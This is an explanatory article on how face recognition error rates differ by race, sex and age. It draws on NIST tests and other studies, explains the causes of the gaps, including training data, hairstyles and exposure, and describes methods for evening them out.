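In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, all three companies restricted sales to police. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its face recognition for at least a year, and in 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft refused to let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated the technology.

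In September 2026, Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill that would prohibit federal agencies from using face recognition (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). The bill would allow exceptions only with explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). Police can buy from other suppliers, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, 10% of US police departments use face recognition.

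## How face matching errors differ by race and sex

The *Gender Shades* audits measured gender classification, and the ACLU tested recognition with one product and 535 politicians. In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published a much larger NIST study of recognition errors, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police photographs, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and pictures taken quickly at border crossings. The study included no images from the internet or surveillance cameras.

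### NIST's 2019 results

Groups differed much more in false matches than in missed matches. False match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. These were the main patterns:

| Groups compared | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | Highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europe | Higher for Africa and the Caribbean in border pictures |
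| Race, in US police photographs | Highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

Individual algorithms can differ from these patterns. Grother and colleagues did not average results across algorithms because a buyer normally uses only one.

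In the police photographs, Black people had more false matches than White people but the fewest missed matches. Both results would follow if an algorithm gave higher similarity scores to any two photographs of Black people, whether or not they showed the same person. With one threshold for everybody, more photographs of different people would then match, and fewer true matches would be missed. NIST describes the same combination of errors in its slides on searches. Grother and colleagues also suggest that the time between photographs may have differed between groups, since ageing makes people harder to recognise.

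Missed matches depended heavily on how the photos were taken. US standards for police photographs, which date from the late 1990s, account for both dark and light skin, but border officers have little time and less control over lighting. In the immigration portraits, missed matches were so rare that the researchers could hardly measure differences between groups. False matches differed between groups even in good portraits, so better cameras alone would not remove those differences.

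Several algorithms developed in China were an exception. Their false match rates for East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than for White faces. Grother saw a possible connection with the photographs developers train on, according to NIST's summary, but the study did not investigate causes.

The other exception concerned one-to-many searches, which NIST tested on 1.6 million police photographs. Many algorithms returned more false positives for African American women. But some developers, including Idemia, submitted algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and these were also among the most accurate. NIST searched databases with equal numbers of, for example, Black and White men, and set the thresholds using the results for White men. Because the numbers were equal, the differences NIST found can't be due to an unrepresentative database, which was Amazon's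 explanation for the ACLU's results.

### The leading systems in NIST's current table

NIST still tests new algorithms, and its table of demographic differences, last updated in March 2025, reports how often each one falsely matches high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. Each algorithm uses one threshold for all of them, set to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. For missed matches, NIST compares portraits with medium-quality airport pictures, using a stricter threshold set to give one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

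The Federation of American Scientists analysed this table in 2026. For the ten best systems, the average ratios of false match rates were:

| Groups compared | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | About 23 |
| Women and men | About 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | About 2.9 |

The top system's ratio between West Africans and Eastern Europeans was lower, at 17.42. But its false match rate was about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Multiplying the three averages in the table gives about 307, so one would expect extremes of this size when the three differences combine. The Federation adds that newer data on somewhat different tasks show similar levels of bias.

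A system can have gaps this large and still be very accurate overall. The best system in January 2025 missed 0.13% of true matches at NIST's threshold for false matches.

Grother (2026) gives a similar example in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June. A 2023 algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics had a false match rate of one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Even the lowest of these rates is about twice the overall rate that NIST sets, presumably because the overall rate includes pairs that are easier to tell apart, such as a man and a woman.

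The Federation warns that the most extreme ratios are also the least reliable. A narrow group, such as West African women over 65, has less data, and dividing one uncertain rate by another increases the uncertainty. The highest and lowest of 50 rates also tend to be ones that chance has pushed up or down.

Wrong labels can also inflate the measured false match rate. If a file holds one person's photographs under two names, the test counts a correct match between them as a false one. At a true rate of one in 15,000, a million comparisons produce about 67 false matches, so 67 mislabeled pairs would double the measured rate. But wrong labels could hardly explain a rate of one in 50, because about 20,000 of the million pairs would have to be mislabeled.

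Country of birth is also an imperfect proxy for race, and cameras and lighting vary between countries. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a trade group's reading of the 2019 study, reports that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, where the largest ethnic group is closely related to Somalis. The association takes this to suggest that the test did not fully separate ethnicity from differences in the photographs or records.

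Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that false match rates differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice. The Federation cites this as a personal communication and gives no data, so readers can't check whether he compared similar people at a similar threshold.

### Summarising the differences in one number

The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group's false match rate by the lowest group's. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes every group into account. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, define it as

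G = (sum of the differences between all pairs of groups, counting each pair twice) / (2 × number of groups × sum of the rates)

Suppose three groups have 1, 4 and 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The worst-to-best ratio is 10/1 = 10. The differences between the groups are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18, or 36 when each pair counts twice. The Gini coefficient is therefore 36/(2 × 3 × 15) = 0.4. It would be 0 if all the rates were equal, and 0.67 if one of the three groups had all the false matches. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of groups grows.

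Both measures can mislead. If the middle group's rate rose from 4 to 10, the ratio would still be 10, and the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.29, making the system look fairer even though no group's rate had improved. The ratio also becomes unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero. NIST therefore also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which depends less on a single very low value. In the original example, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 10, or 3.42, and dividing 10 by it gives 2.9.

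Gini coefficients from different sources may not be comparable. NIST describes its version as the mean absolute difference across all groups divided by the mean, without the 2 in the formula above. Taken literally, that description gives 0.8 for the example instead of 0.4.

### How a search magnifies a difference

A tiny false match rate adds up over the many comparisons in a search. With N faces in the database and independent comparisons, the false positive identification rate is

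FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

The table applies this to two groups, one with a false match rate ten times as high as the other's:

| Faces in the database | FPIR, FMR of 1 in a million | FPIR, FMR of 10 in a million | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 53.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% | 36.8 |

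With 10,000 faces, the ratio between the groups is still nearly ten, but the gap has grown from almost nothing to 8.5 percentage points. In much larger databases the ratio shrinks, but only because no rate can exceed 100%. Operators usually raise the threshold as a database grows, which lowers the false match rate for everyone but does not by itself make the groups' rates equal.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, about one innocent visitor in 2,000 triggers an alarm, or about five a day if 10,000 people visit daily. If the rate were ten times as high for some visitors, 10,000 of them would trigger about 50 alarms.

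The makeup of the database also matters, because the software is more likely to falsely match two people from the same group. In another of Grother's examples, a database has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second and zero between them. About 20% of searches for people from the first group (20,000 × 0.00001) then return a false match, compared with 0.8% for the second (80,000 × 0.0000001). The 100-fold difference in false match rates becomes a 25-fold difference in search results because the second group has four times as many people in the database. With the group sizes reversed, the formula gives about 55% and 0.2%, a difference of about 275-fold.

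*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) confirmed this effect with real searches. False matches were about ten times less common between groups than within them. Women had more false matches than men when the database was balanced, and the gap grew when most of the faces were women's, but men could have more false matches when most of the faces were men's.

According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, most search algorithms compare the probe with each stored face separately, as the formula assumes, but the formula fails for a significant minority that do not. Some of these keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows, and only actual searches can show how their error rates differ between groups. The formula also does not apply when police switch the threshold off.

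### Relative and absolute differences

The Security Industry Association argues that large ratios between very small numbers give a false impression. In one of its examples from the 2019 study, an algorithm had a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for White men. The rates for Black women and Black men are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for White men, but none exceeds one in a thousand. Of 116 algorithms tested on police photographs, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex.

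The association adds that many databases are small, such as the list of 250 passengers on a flight. But at the rates in its own example, the formula still gives a Black woman who is not on a list of that size a 22% chance of a false match, compared with 2.5% for a White man. Few people at a boarding gate are missing from the passenger list, so few errors would follow. When a shop checks its customers against a list of 250 suspected thieves, almost none of them are on it, so these chances apply to almost every customer.

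The Federation of American Scientists agrees that ratios between groups' error rates hardly matter when errors are rare enough, such as one in a billion for one group and two in a billion for another. It considers the ratios important in criminal investigations, where photographs are often poor and errors much more common. Better accuracy can also encourage wider use. If a system's error rate halves but searches triple, total errors rise by half.

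The association also reports that the most accurate systems had "undetectable" differences. That result comes from the 2019 searches of police photographs and does not apply to verification, where the ten best systems of 2025 still had large gaps. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with 12 million people in the database, and in the top tier for fairness in false positives. However, Grother's slides from June show a 44-fold difference between groups in a test that searches visa photographs for people crossing the border.

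For police investigations, the association and Grother and colleagues both consider differences in false positives unimportant, because the software returns a fixed number of candidates for any search. A person then has to reject the wrong ones. But some lists contain closer lookalikes than others. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that strangers near the top of the list look more alike as the database grows. If an algorithm also gives strangers from one group higher scores, people reviewing searches for that group may face harder choices.

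### Surveillance images, blur and compression

NIST's portraits are much clearer than a typical surveillance picture. The Federation reports that the best system for police photographs missed about one true match in 500 on those photographs, but about one in 30 when it searched visa photographs for faces captured at a kiosk. Very low resolution can also produce false matches. In one comparison in Grother's slides, a face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score with a stranger's.

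Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, searched good portraits using blurred or low-resolution probe images. They found that accuracy could fall sharply in these conditions, and that it differed much more between men and women than between African Americans and White people.

Researchers have few surveillance images of people whose identity and race they know. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) therefore used image generators to create 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. He made passport photographs, degraded surveillance stills and simulated video of them. He tested a commercial system that forensic laboratories use and seven open-source systems. For each type of image, he set one threshold to give a false match rate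 of 0.1%.

Error rates hardly differed between the groups in passport photographs. In the surveillance stills and video, people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while Europeans had almost none. The commercial system missed 17.1% of true matches in the stills and 44.0% in the video.

The passport result seems to contradict NIST's findings. One possible reason is that Geradts had removed artificial people whose portraits looked too much alike, which would eliminate many likely false matches. This filter rejected 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones, because the generator produced less varied faces for some groups.

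That lack of variety could also have exaggerated the differences in the surveillance images. The differences were about half as large when Geradts used a second generator, so he checked the results on photographs of real people. White faces had 0.17 times the average false match rate in the Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) collection and 0.13 times the average in Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW). The order of the other groups was less consistent. Black faces had 0.72 times the average rate in BFW but the highest rate in RFW, at 1.63 times the average.

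These differences affect evidence in court. Forensic experts can convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using a single conversion rule for everyone overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others. When a rule fitted to each group would give a ratio of 1,000, the single rule would give an average of about 2,100 for Indonesian faces and 390 for Northern European ones. The newest system was the most accurate on surveillance stills but had the largest spread between groups on video.

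Compression can also widen the gaps. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, a study from Innovatrics, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed portraits to 1,024 bytes so that they would fit into a barcode on an identity document. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. JPEG 2000 increased the gap in this rate between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points in three of the recognition models, while other formats added at most 1.7 points. The errors did not rise steadily with darker skin.

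### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also compare faces, although most aren't specially trained for it. Öztürk and colleagues asked nine fairly small open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person, and excluded one that gave only two different scores. The other eight did much better on IJB-C, a US government collection with many pictures per person, than on RFW, which has only a few per person.

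The group with the most errors depended on the dataset. White people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models on IJB-C, while African people had the highest in all eight on RFW. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, had an equal error rate of 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. These figures use a separate threshold for each group. With one shared threshold, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate on RFW was 4.8 times as high for the group with the highest rate as for the group with the lowest.

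The model Ovis1.5 had by far the lowest Gini coefficient on RFW, 0.02 compared with 0.29 for FaceLLM-8B, because it performed about equally badly on every group. Its equal error rate was 49%, about the same as guessing.

Öztürk and colleagues could not measure differences reliably at stricter thresholds because they had only 670 to 800 comparisons within each of the three smaller ethnic groups in IJB-C. A false match rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false match in each of these groups. The best group had no false matches, so the worst-to-best ratio became infinite.

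Google's Gemini was more accurate in an April 2026 test on BFW, reported in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias in Omnimodal Language Models*. It classified 90.0% of pairs correctly on average, but only 80.1% for Asian women, its lowest result for any group. The paper also names Asian women as the lowest-scoring group for Google's smaller Gemma model, at 69.3%, but its table lists another group at 64.2%.

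## Why error rates differ between groups

A false match occurs when the vectors of two different people are too close together. A missed match occurs when the vectors of two photographs of the same person are too far apart. The Federation of American Scientists links missed matches mainly to poor photographs and covered faces, and false matches to different people whom the system has trouble telling apart. An explanation for one kind of error may therefore not apply to the other. The best-known explanation, skewed training data, mainly concerns false matches, where the gaps between groups are largest.

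### Learning to tell people apart

Training adjusts a network until it can tell apart the people in its training photographs. If few of those people belong to a group, the network gets little practice at telling members of that group apart. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that 84.5% of the faces in CASIA-WebFace, a common training collection, are White and 1.6% are Indian. If training drew pairs of photographs at random, about 71% of the pairs would show two White people (0.845 × 0.845) and 0.026% would show two Indian people, so White pairs would be nearly 2,800 times as common.

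The network can also separate an Indian person from most others in the collection by features that differ between groups, such as skin colour, but those features are little help in telling two Indian people apart. The Federation gives the extreme example of a training collection with only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another.

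Photos of different people from such a group then get vectors that are close together and similarity scores that are too high. When Wang and colleagues plotted the vectors from a network they had trained on CASIA-WebFace, the faces formed almost completely separate clusters by race.

Even slightly higher scores can cause many more false matches, because the threshold is far above the average score for strangers. Suppose the scores in one group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. This is what happens in other groups with higher average scores:

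| Increase in average score, in standard deviations | False matches per 100,000 comparisons | Compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | – |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 23 | 7.3 times |
| 1 | 135 | 43 times |

In this example, a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations would produce the 23-fold difference between West Africans and Eastern Europeans in the leading systems. The ratio also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were only two standard deviations above the average, a shift of 0.5 would almost triple the false matches. Experiments on difficult photographs, where errors are common, can therefore show much smaller ratios than NIST's tests.

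### Where the training photographs came from

Developers needed millions of photographs with names attached, and the internet supplied them mostly for famous people. Labeled Faces in the Wild took its names from news captions, and later collections such as MS-Celeb-1M relied on celebrities, who have many pictures online at different ages and in different lighting. Wang and colleagues give the racial make-up of four collections, in per cent:

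| Collection | White | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (training) | 84.5 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| MS-Celeb-1M (training) | 76.3 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| VGGFace2 (training) | 74.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (testing) | 69.9 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |

Because the test collection had a similar skew, a network could do badly on Indian faces and still get an excellent overall score.

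Most of the people in these collections are also men. Women make up 40% of the people in VGGFace2 and about 27% of those in a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, according to *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020). *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still describes training collections as mostly celebrity pictures with large demographic imbalances. Commercial developers seldom disclose their training data, though Meta and Google have trained systems on photographs their users uploaded and labelled.

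Early evidence that training data affect error rates came from comparing algorithms by region. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), Phillips and colleagues found that Western algorithms did better on White faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The Federation considers skewed data the likely reason.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in commercial products, which they tested on pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. Microsoft's and Amazon's products averaged 89.0% accuracy on White pairs and 82.3% on Asian pairs. Two Chinese products, Face++ and Baidu, averaged 91.5% on White pairs and 91.4% on Asian pairs. But companies differ in their methods as well as their data, so isolating the effect of the data requires training the same network on different collections.

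### Changing the racial mix

Wang and colleagues did this with a collection of 14,000 celebrities, 3,500 from each of four races. They also trained networks on 7,000 people of a single race and tested each one on that race. The error rates on difficult pairs, in per cent, were:

| Training photographs | White | Indian | African | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 7.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
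| Equal numbers of each race | 6.1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Only the race tested | 6.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.7 |

Training on a balanced collection cut the gap in error rates between White and Asian faces from 8.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Errors fell even for White faces, although the balanced collection had far fewer pictures of White people than CASIA-WebFace. It also had more people and more photographs in total, which may account for some of the improvement.

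The last row is harder to explain by a lack of training on African faces, because a network trained only on African faces still made more errors on them than a network trained only on White faces made on White ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to extract information from photographs of darker skin, especially in poor light. The test may also have been harder for some races than for others, because they chose the difficult pairs by similarity score, which does not guarantee equal difficulty.

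Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on 89 racial mixes and tested them on Wang's difficult pairs. Each mix had 5,000 people, with 18 photographs per person. When the four groups had equal shares, accuracy was 71.7% for both African and Asian faces, 75.3% for Indian faces and 80.7% for White faces. Increasing the African share to 30% and reducing the others equally raised accuracy to 73.0% for African faces and lowered it to 79.3% for White faces. It barely changed accuracy for the other two groups or the overall average.

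The uneven mix was therefore slightly fairer, but White faces were still the easiest to recognize by a wide margin. The researchers measured unfairness by the variance of the four accuracies, which was 13.5 for equal shares and 8.2 for the 30% mix. Chance may explain part of this difference, since the variance ranged from 9.3 to 12.2 across three mixes that all had a 28% African share and differed only slightly in the other shares.

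The network trained only on Asian faces was right for 71.8% of Asian pairs, while the one trained only on White faces was right for 76.4% of them. The training collection had equal numbers of people from each race, but Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in it than in the test, which may explain this result. Wang's team aligned and cropped all faces to a standard size before training, and its Asian-only network did slightly better on Asian faces than its balanced one, which fits this explanation.

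Gwilliam and colleagues doubt that face size fully explains the differences in error rates. White and African training faces were both about the right size, so if size were the whole explanation, the fairest training mix should have contained equal numbers of each, but it did not.

### Changing the share of women

Albiero and colleagues trained 42 networks on collections with different shares of women. These are the percentages of true matches that their best combination of data and training method missed in police photographs, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000:

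| Women in training data | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.29 | 9.09 | 1.65 | 5.21 |
| 75% | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 2.55 | 0.76 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 3.49 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 5.06 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.19 |

With equal shares, women still had more missed matches than men. The gap was smallest with 75% women, but for White people this was mostly because the results for men got worse. (The paper's abstract reports that mostly male data minimise the gap, but its tables and conclusion support 75% women.)

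Photographs of men also helped the network recognize women. The researchers made a larger balanced collection by removing about 37,000 men from the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The network missed 0.91% of true matches for White women when trained on this balanced collection, compared with 0.61% when trained on the full one. The photographs of men presumably helped because many features that distinguish one man from another also distinguish one woman from another.

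Balanced training does not equalise false matches either. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that similarity scores were too high for photographs of different women and too low for photographs of the same woman. The difference in accuracy between women and men persisted after balanced training, and also when they used only photographs with neutral expressions, level heads or uncovered foreheads.

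### Hair and the visible part of the face

Hairstyles can explain many of women's missed matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, describes how researchers measured how much of each police photograph the visible face filled. The face filled 25% to 45% for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, partly because women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces.

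The researchers masked every picture to the same area, then paired each woman's picture with a man's that showed nearly the same parts of the face. They used the same network as before, so only the test pictures changed. Missed matches became as rare for Black and White women as for men, or slightly rarer. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the gap between women and men narrowed but did not close. Hairstyles vary between cultures, which may be why NIST did not always find more missed matches for women.

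Women still had more false matches after this adjustment, and differences in face width, height and proportions did not explain the gap. The network placed photographs of different women closer together than photographs of different men. The review concludes that women's faces are inherently more alike, but the network was trained mostly on photographs of men, which may partly explain the closer placement.

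### Skin tone, exposure and cameras

The review also describes a test of whether dark skin itself causes false matches. Researchers took police photographs of Black men, selected pairs of strangers whose similarity scores were just above a strict threshold, and compared them with pairs of average similarity. If dark skin caused false matches, the darkest skin types should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs, but the two sets had almost the same mix of skin types. The result was the same after they corrected the colours and added more raters. Because the test included only Black men, it cannot rule out other causes of the difference between Black and White people.

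Colour correction matters because lighting can change how skin tone appears. In 150 photographs of one Black person, software mostly rated the skin as type I to III, the lighter half of the scale. After correction, it mostly rated the skin as type III to V.

Underexposure can also remove detail from a face, leaving an algorithm with less information. Photographing dark skin requires a camera that can record a wide range of brightness. Photography has long favoured light skin. For decades, laboratories adjusted colour prints using Kodak reference cards that showed a White woman, and Kodak did not introduce a card with Black, Asian and White women until the 1990s.

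Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the effect of exposure in 127,319 police photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average brightness of the skin was about 140 for Black people and 190 for White people. The researchers tested an open system, ArcFace, and an unnamed commercial one, and set each threshold to give White men about 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The table compares pairs of well-exposed photographs with the poorly exposed pairs typical of each group, in which both pictures were much too dark (Black people) or much too bright (White people):

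| False matches per 100,000 | ArcFace, good exposure | ArcFace, poor exposure | Commercial, good exposure | Commercial, poor exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| White women | 35.9 | 101.4 | 52.8 | 92.1 |
| Black men | 37.4 | 46.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Black women | 327.3 | 518.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

Poor exposure increased false matches in every group, but it explains little of the racial gap. With ArcFace, Black women had nine times as many false matches as White women even in well-exposed photographs, but with the commercial system they had half as many as White women. Both systems were tested on the same photographs, so the reversal must come from the systems.

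When one photograph was dark and the other bright, false matches became rarer, but so did correct ones, because differences in lighting lower the similarity score of two photographs whether or not they show the same person.

Exposure explains more of the racial gap in missed matches. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared similarity scores for pairs of photographs of the same woman, using Black and White women from one police collection. White women had lower scores, which makes missed matches more likely. When the researchers used only pairs with almost equal brightness, the gap between the groups' scores shrank by up to 47%. Selecting pairs by how brightness varied across the face reduced it by up to 58%. These were the largest reductions from several selections, so at least two-fifths of the gap remained.

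Too much light was part of the problem. The researchers looked at photographs of White women in which most of the skin had similar brightness. In 40% of them, at least a quarter of the skin area was almost pure white, which hides facial detail.

### Poor images and wrong labels

Blur, low resolution and turned heads mainly cause missed matches, and they affect some groups more than others. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that Black and Asian women generally had more missed matches than other groups, and that the gaps grew as the images got worse. Black people, particularly women, tended to have more false matches, but those gaps shrank as the images got worse. Geradts instead found that gaps in false matches were wider in worse images, perhaps partly because he set a new threshold for each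 type of image.

According to the Federation, a poor probe image can also match an equally poor database image of someone else. A shop with a poor camera and poor database images could therefore get many false matches even if its software did well in NIST's tests.

Wrong labels in the training data can cause both false matches and missed matches. If two people share a label, training pulls their vectors together, which should increase false matches. If one person's photographs are split between two labels, training pushes the vectors for those photographs apart, which should increase missed matches.

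Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer suspect that mislabelled pictures caused one of their networks to fail. The network, trained on VGGFace2, found about 0.01% of true matches in a difficult test with a strict threshold. Another network, trained on the same number of people from the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, found 42% for men and 21% for women. The researchers did not check whether wrong labels were more common for some groups. The Federation thinks that wrong labels in test records may also be more common in some countries, which would distort the measured gaps.

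### Differences that remain after adjustment

Geradts tested several explanations together in his study of synthetic faces. He used a statistical model to estimate how much ancestry affected similarity scores between strangers. The effect fell from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations when he adjusted for image quality, gender, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair. In the bell-curve example above, shifts of those sizes would multiply false matches by 5.4 and 4.1, so these factors leave most of the difference unexplained.

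Some of the remainder may come from the image generator, since ancestry groups whose generated faces varied less tended to have more false matches (correlation 0.71). Geradts did not repeat the adjustment on his photographs of real people.

NIST has tested successive versions of companies' software under the same conditions. The Federation found that some companies greatly reduced the ratio between groups' false match rates within two or three years. Others did not, and for some the ratio increased. Because the faces and cameras stayed the same, developers' choices must affect the size of the gap. Because companies keep their training data and methods private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from changes to the network or its training.

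## Methods for evening out face recognition errors

Developers can try to even out error rates across groups by changing the photographs a network learns from, the way it learns, or the rule that decides whether a similarity score counts as a match. All three can narrow the gap, but sometimes only by adding errors for the group that had fewer.

### Balanced collections

The Federation of American Scientists credits balanced training data for the sharp fall in errors on darker-skinned women in Microsoft's gender classifier after the *Gender Shades* audit. To train face recognition models, researchers often use BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities, with 7,000 people in each of four groups labelled African, Asian, Indian and White. According to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its creators selected people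 from MS-Celeb-1M using their nationality and the output of Face++, a commercial face analysis service. The balance therefore depends partly on a classifier's predictions of race.

Pictures of different groups may not be comparable even when each group has the same number of people. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces were larger in this collection, which also has about 16% fewer pictures of Indian people than of White people. Cropping can remove the difference in size, but developers can only correct differences they have noticed. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) points out that the collection is balanced only in its discrete labels, and proposes continuous labels, which could also describe people of mixed ancestry.

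*FairFace* does not identify the people in its photographs, so a network can't learn from it to tell individuals apart. The main collections have these uses:

| Collection | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface | 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities | Training recognition networks |
| Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) | 24,000 pairs of photographs in four ethnic groups | Testing recognition |
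| FairFace | Faces without identities | Training and testing classifiers of race, gender and age |
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people | Testing recognition and other tasks |

### Consent and its cost

IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The dataset used about a million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and added measurements of each face. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but the people in them had not agreed to have their faces analysed. Some objected when they found out.

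In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that such licences settle privacy concerns. They reviewed 27 collections used to test fairness. Only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

For Sony AI's FHIBE collection, paid participants from 81 countries and areas submitted pictures of themselves. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Participants reported their own ancestry and pronouns, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that users may not train models on FHIBE, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

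FHIBE is also far too small to train a recognition network. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318, which raises the cost to about $30 per usable picture. At that price, a collection the size of BUPT-Balancedface would cost about $39 million, not including legal advice and quality checks. Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding pictures of people already in a collection can improve accuracy more than adding new people, so collectors might save money by asking each participant for more pictures.

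As a test set, FHIBE can help explain errors. Three recognition networks were less accurate for people who use *she* and *her*, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety in these people's hairstyles. They suggest that developers make networks less sensitive to hairstyle rather than collect more pictures of groups that already face heavy surveillance. But FHIBE has too few pictures of narrow groups to measure rare errors in them. When the researchers divided it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had nine pictures, which make at most 36 pairs.

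Computer-generated faces could reduce the need for real participants. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) identified the group for which a classifier was least accurate, then used an image generator to add varied training pictures of that group. This was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for that group. However, the classifier predicted attributes of a face, not identity. Training a recognition network would require several pictures of each invented person, and the people would have to look clearly different from one another. The generator that Geradts used produced less varied faces for some groups, so training on such faces could leave the network with the same weakness.

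### Training against the closest lookalikes

ArcFace is a common method for training face recognition networks. It gives each person in the training set a centre, a vector that represents all their photographs. Training moves each photograph's vector towards the centre for the person it shows and away from the other centres. When ArcFace calculates the error, it adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph's vector and the correct centre, which forces the network to place them closer together.

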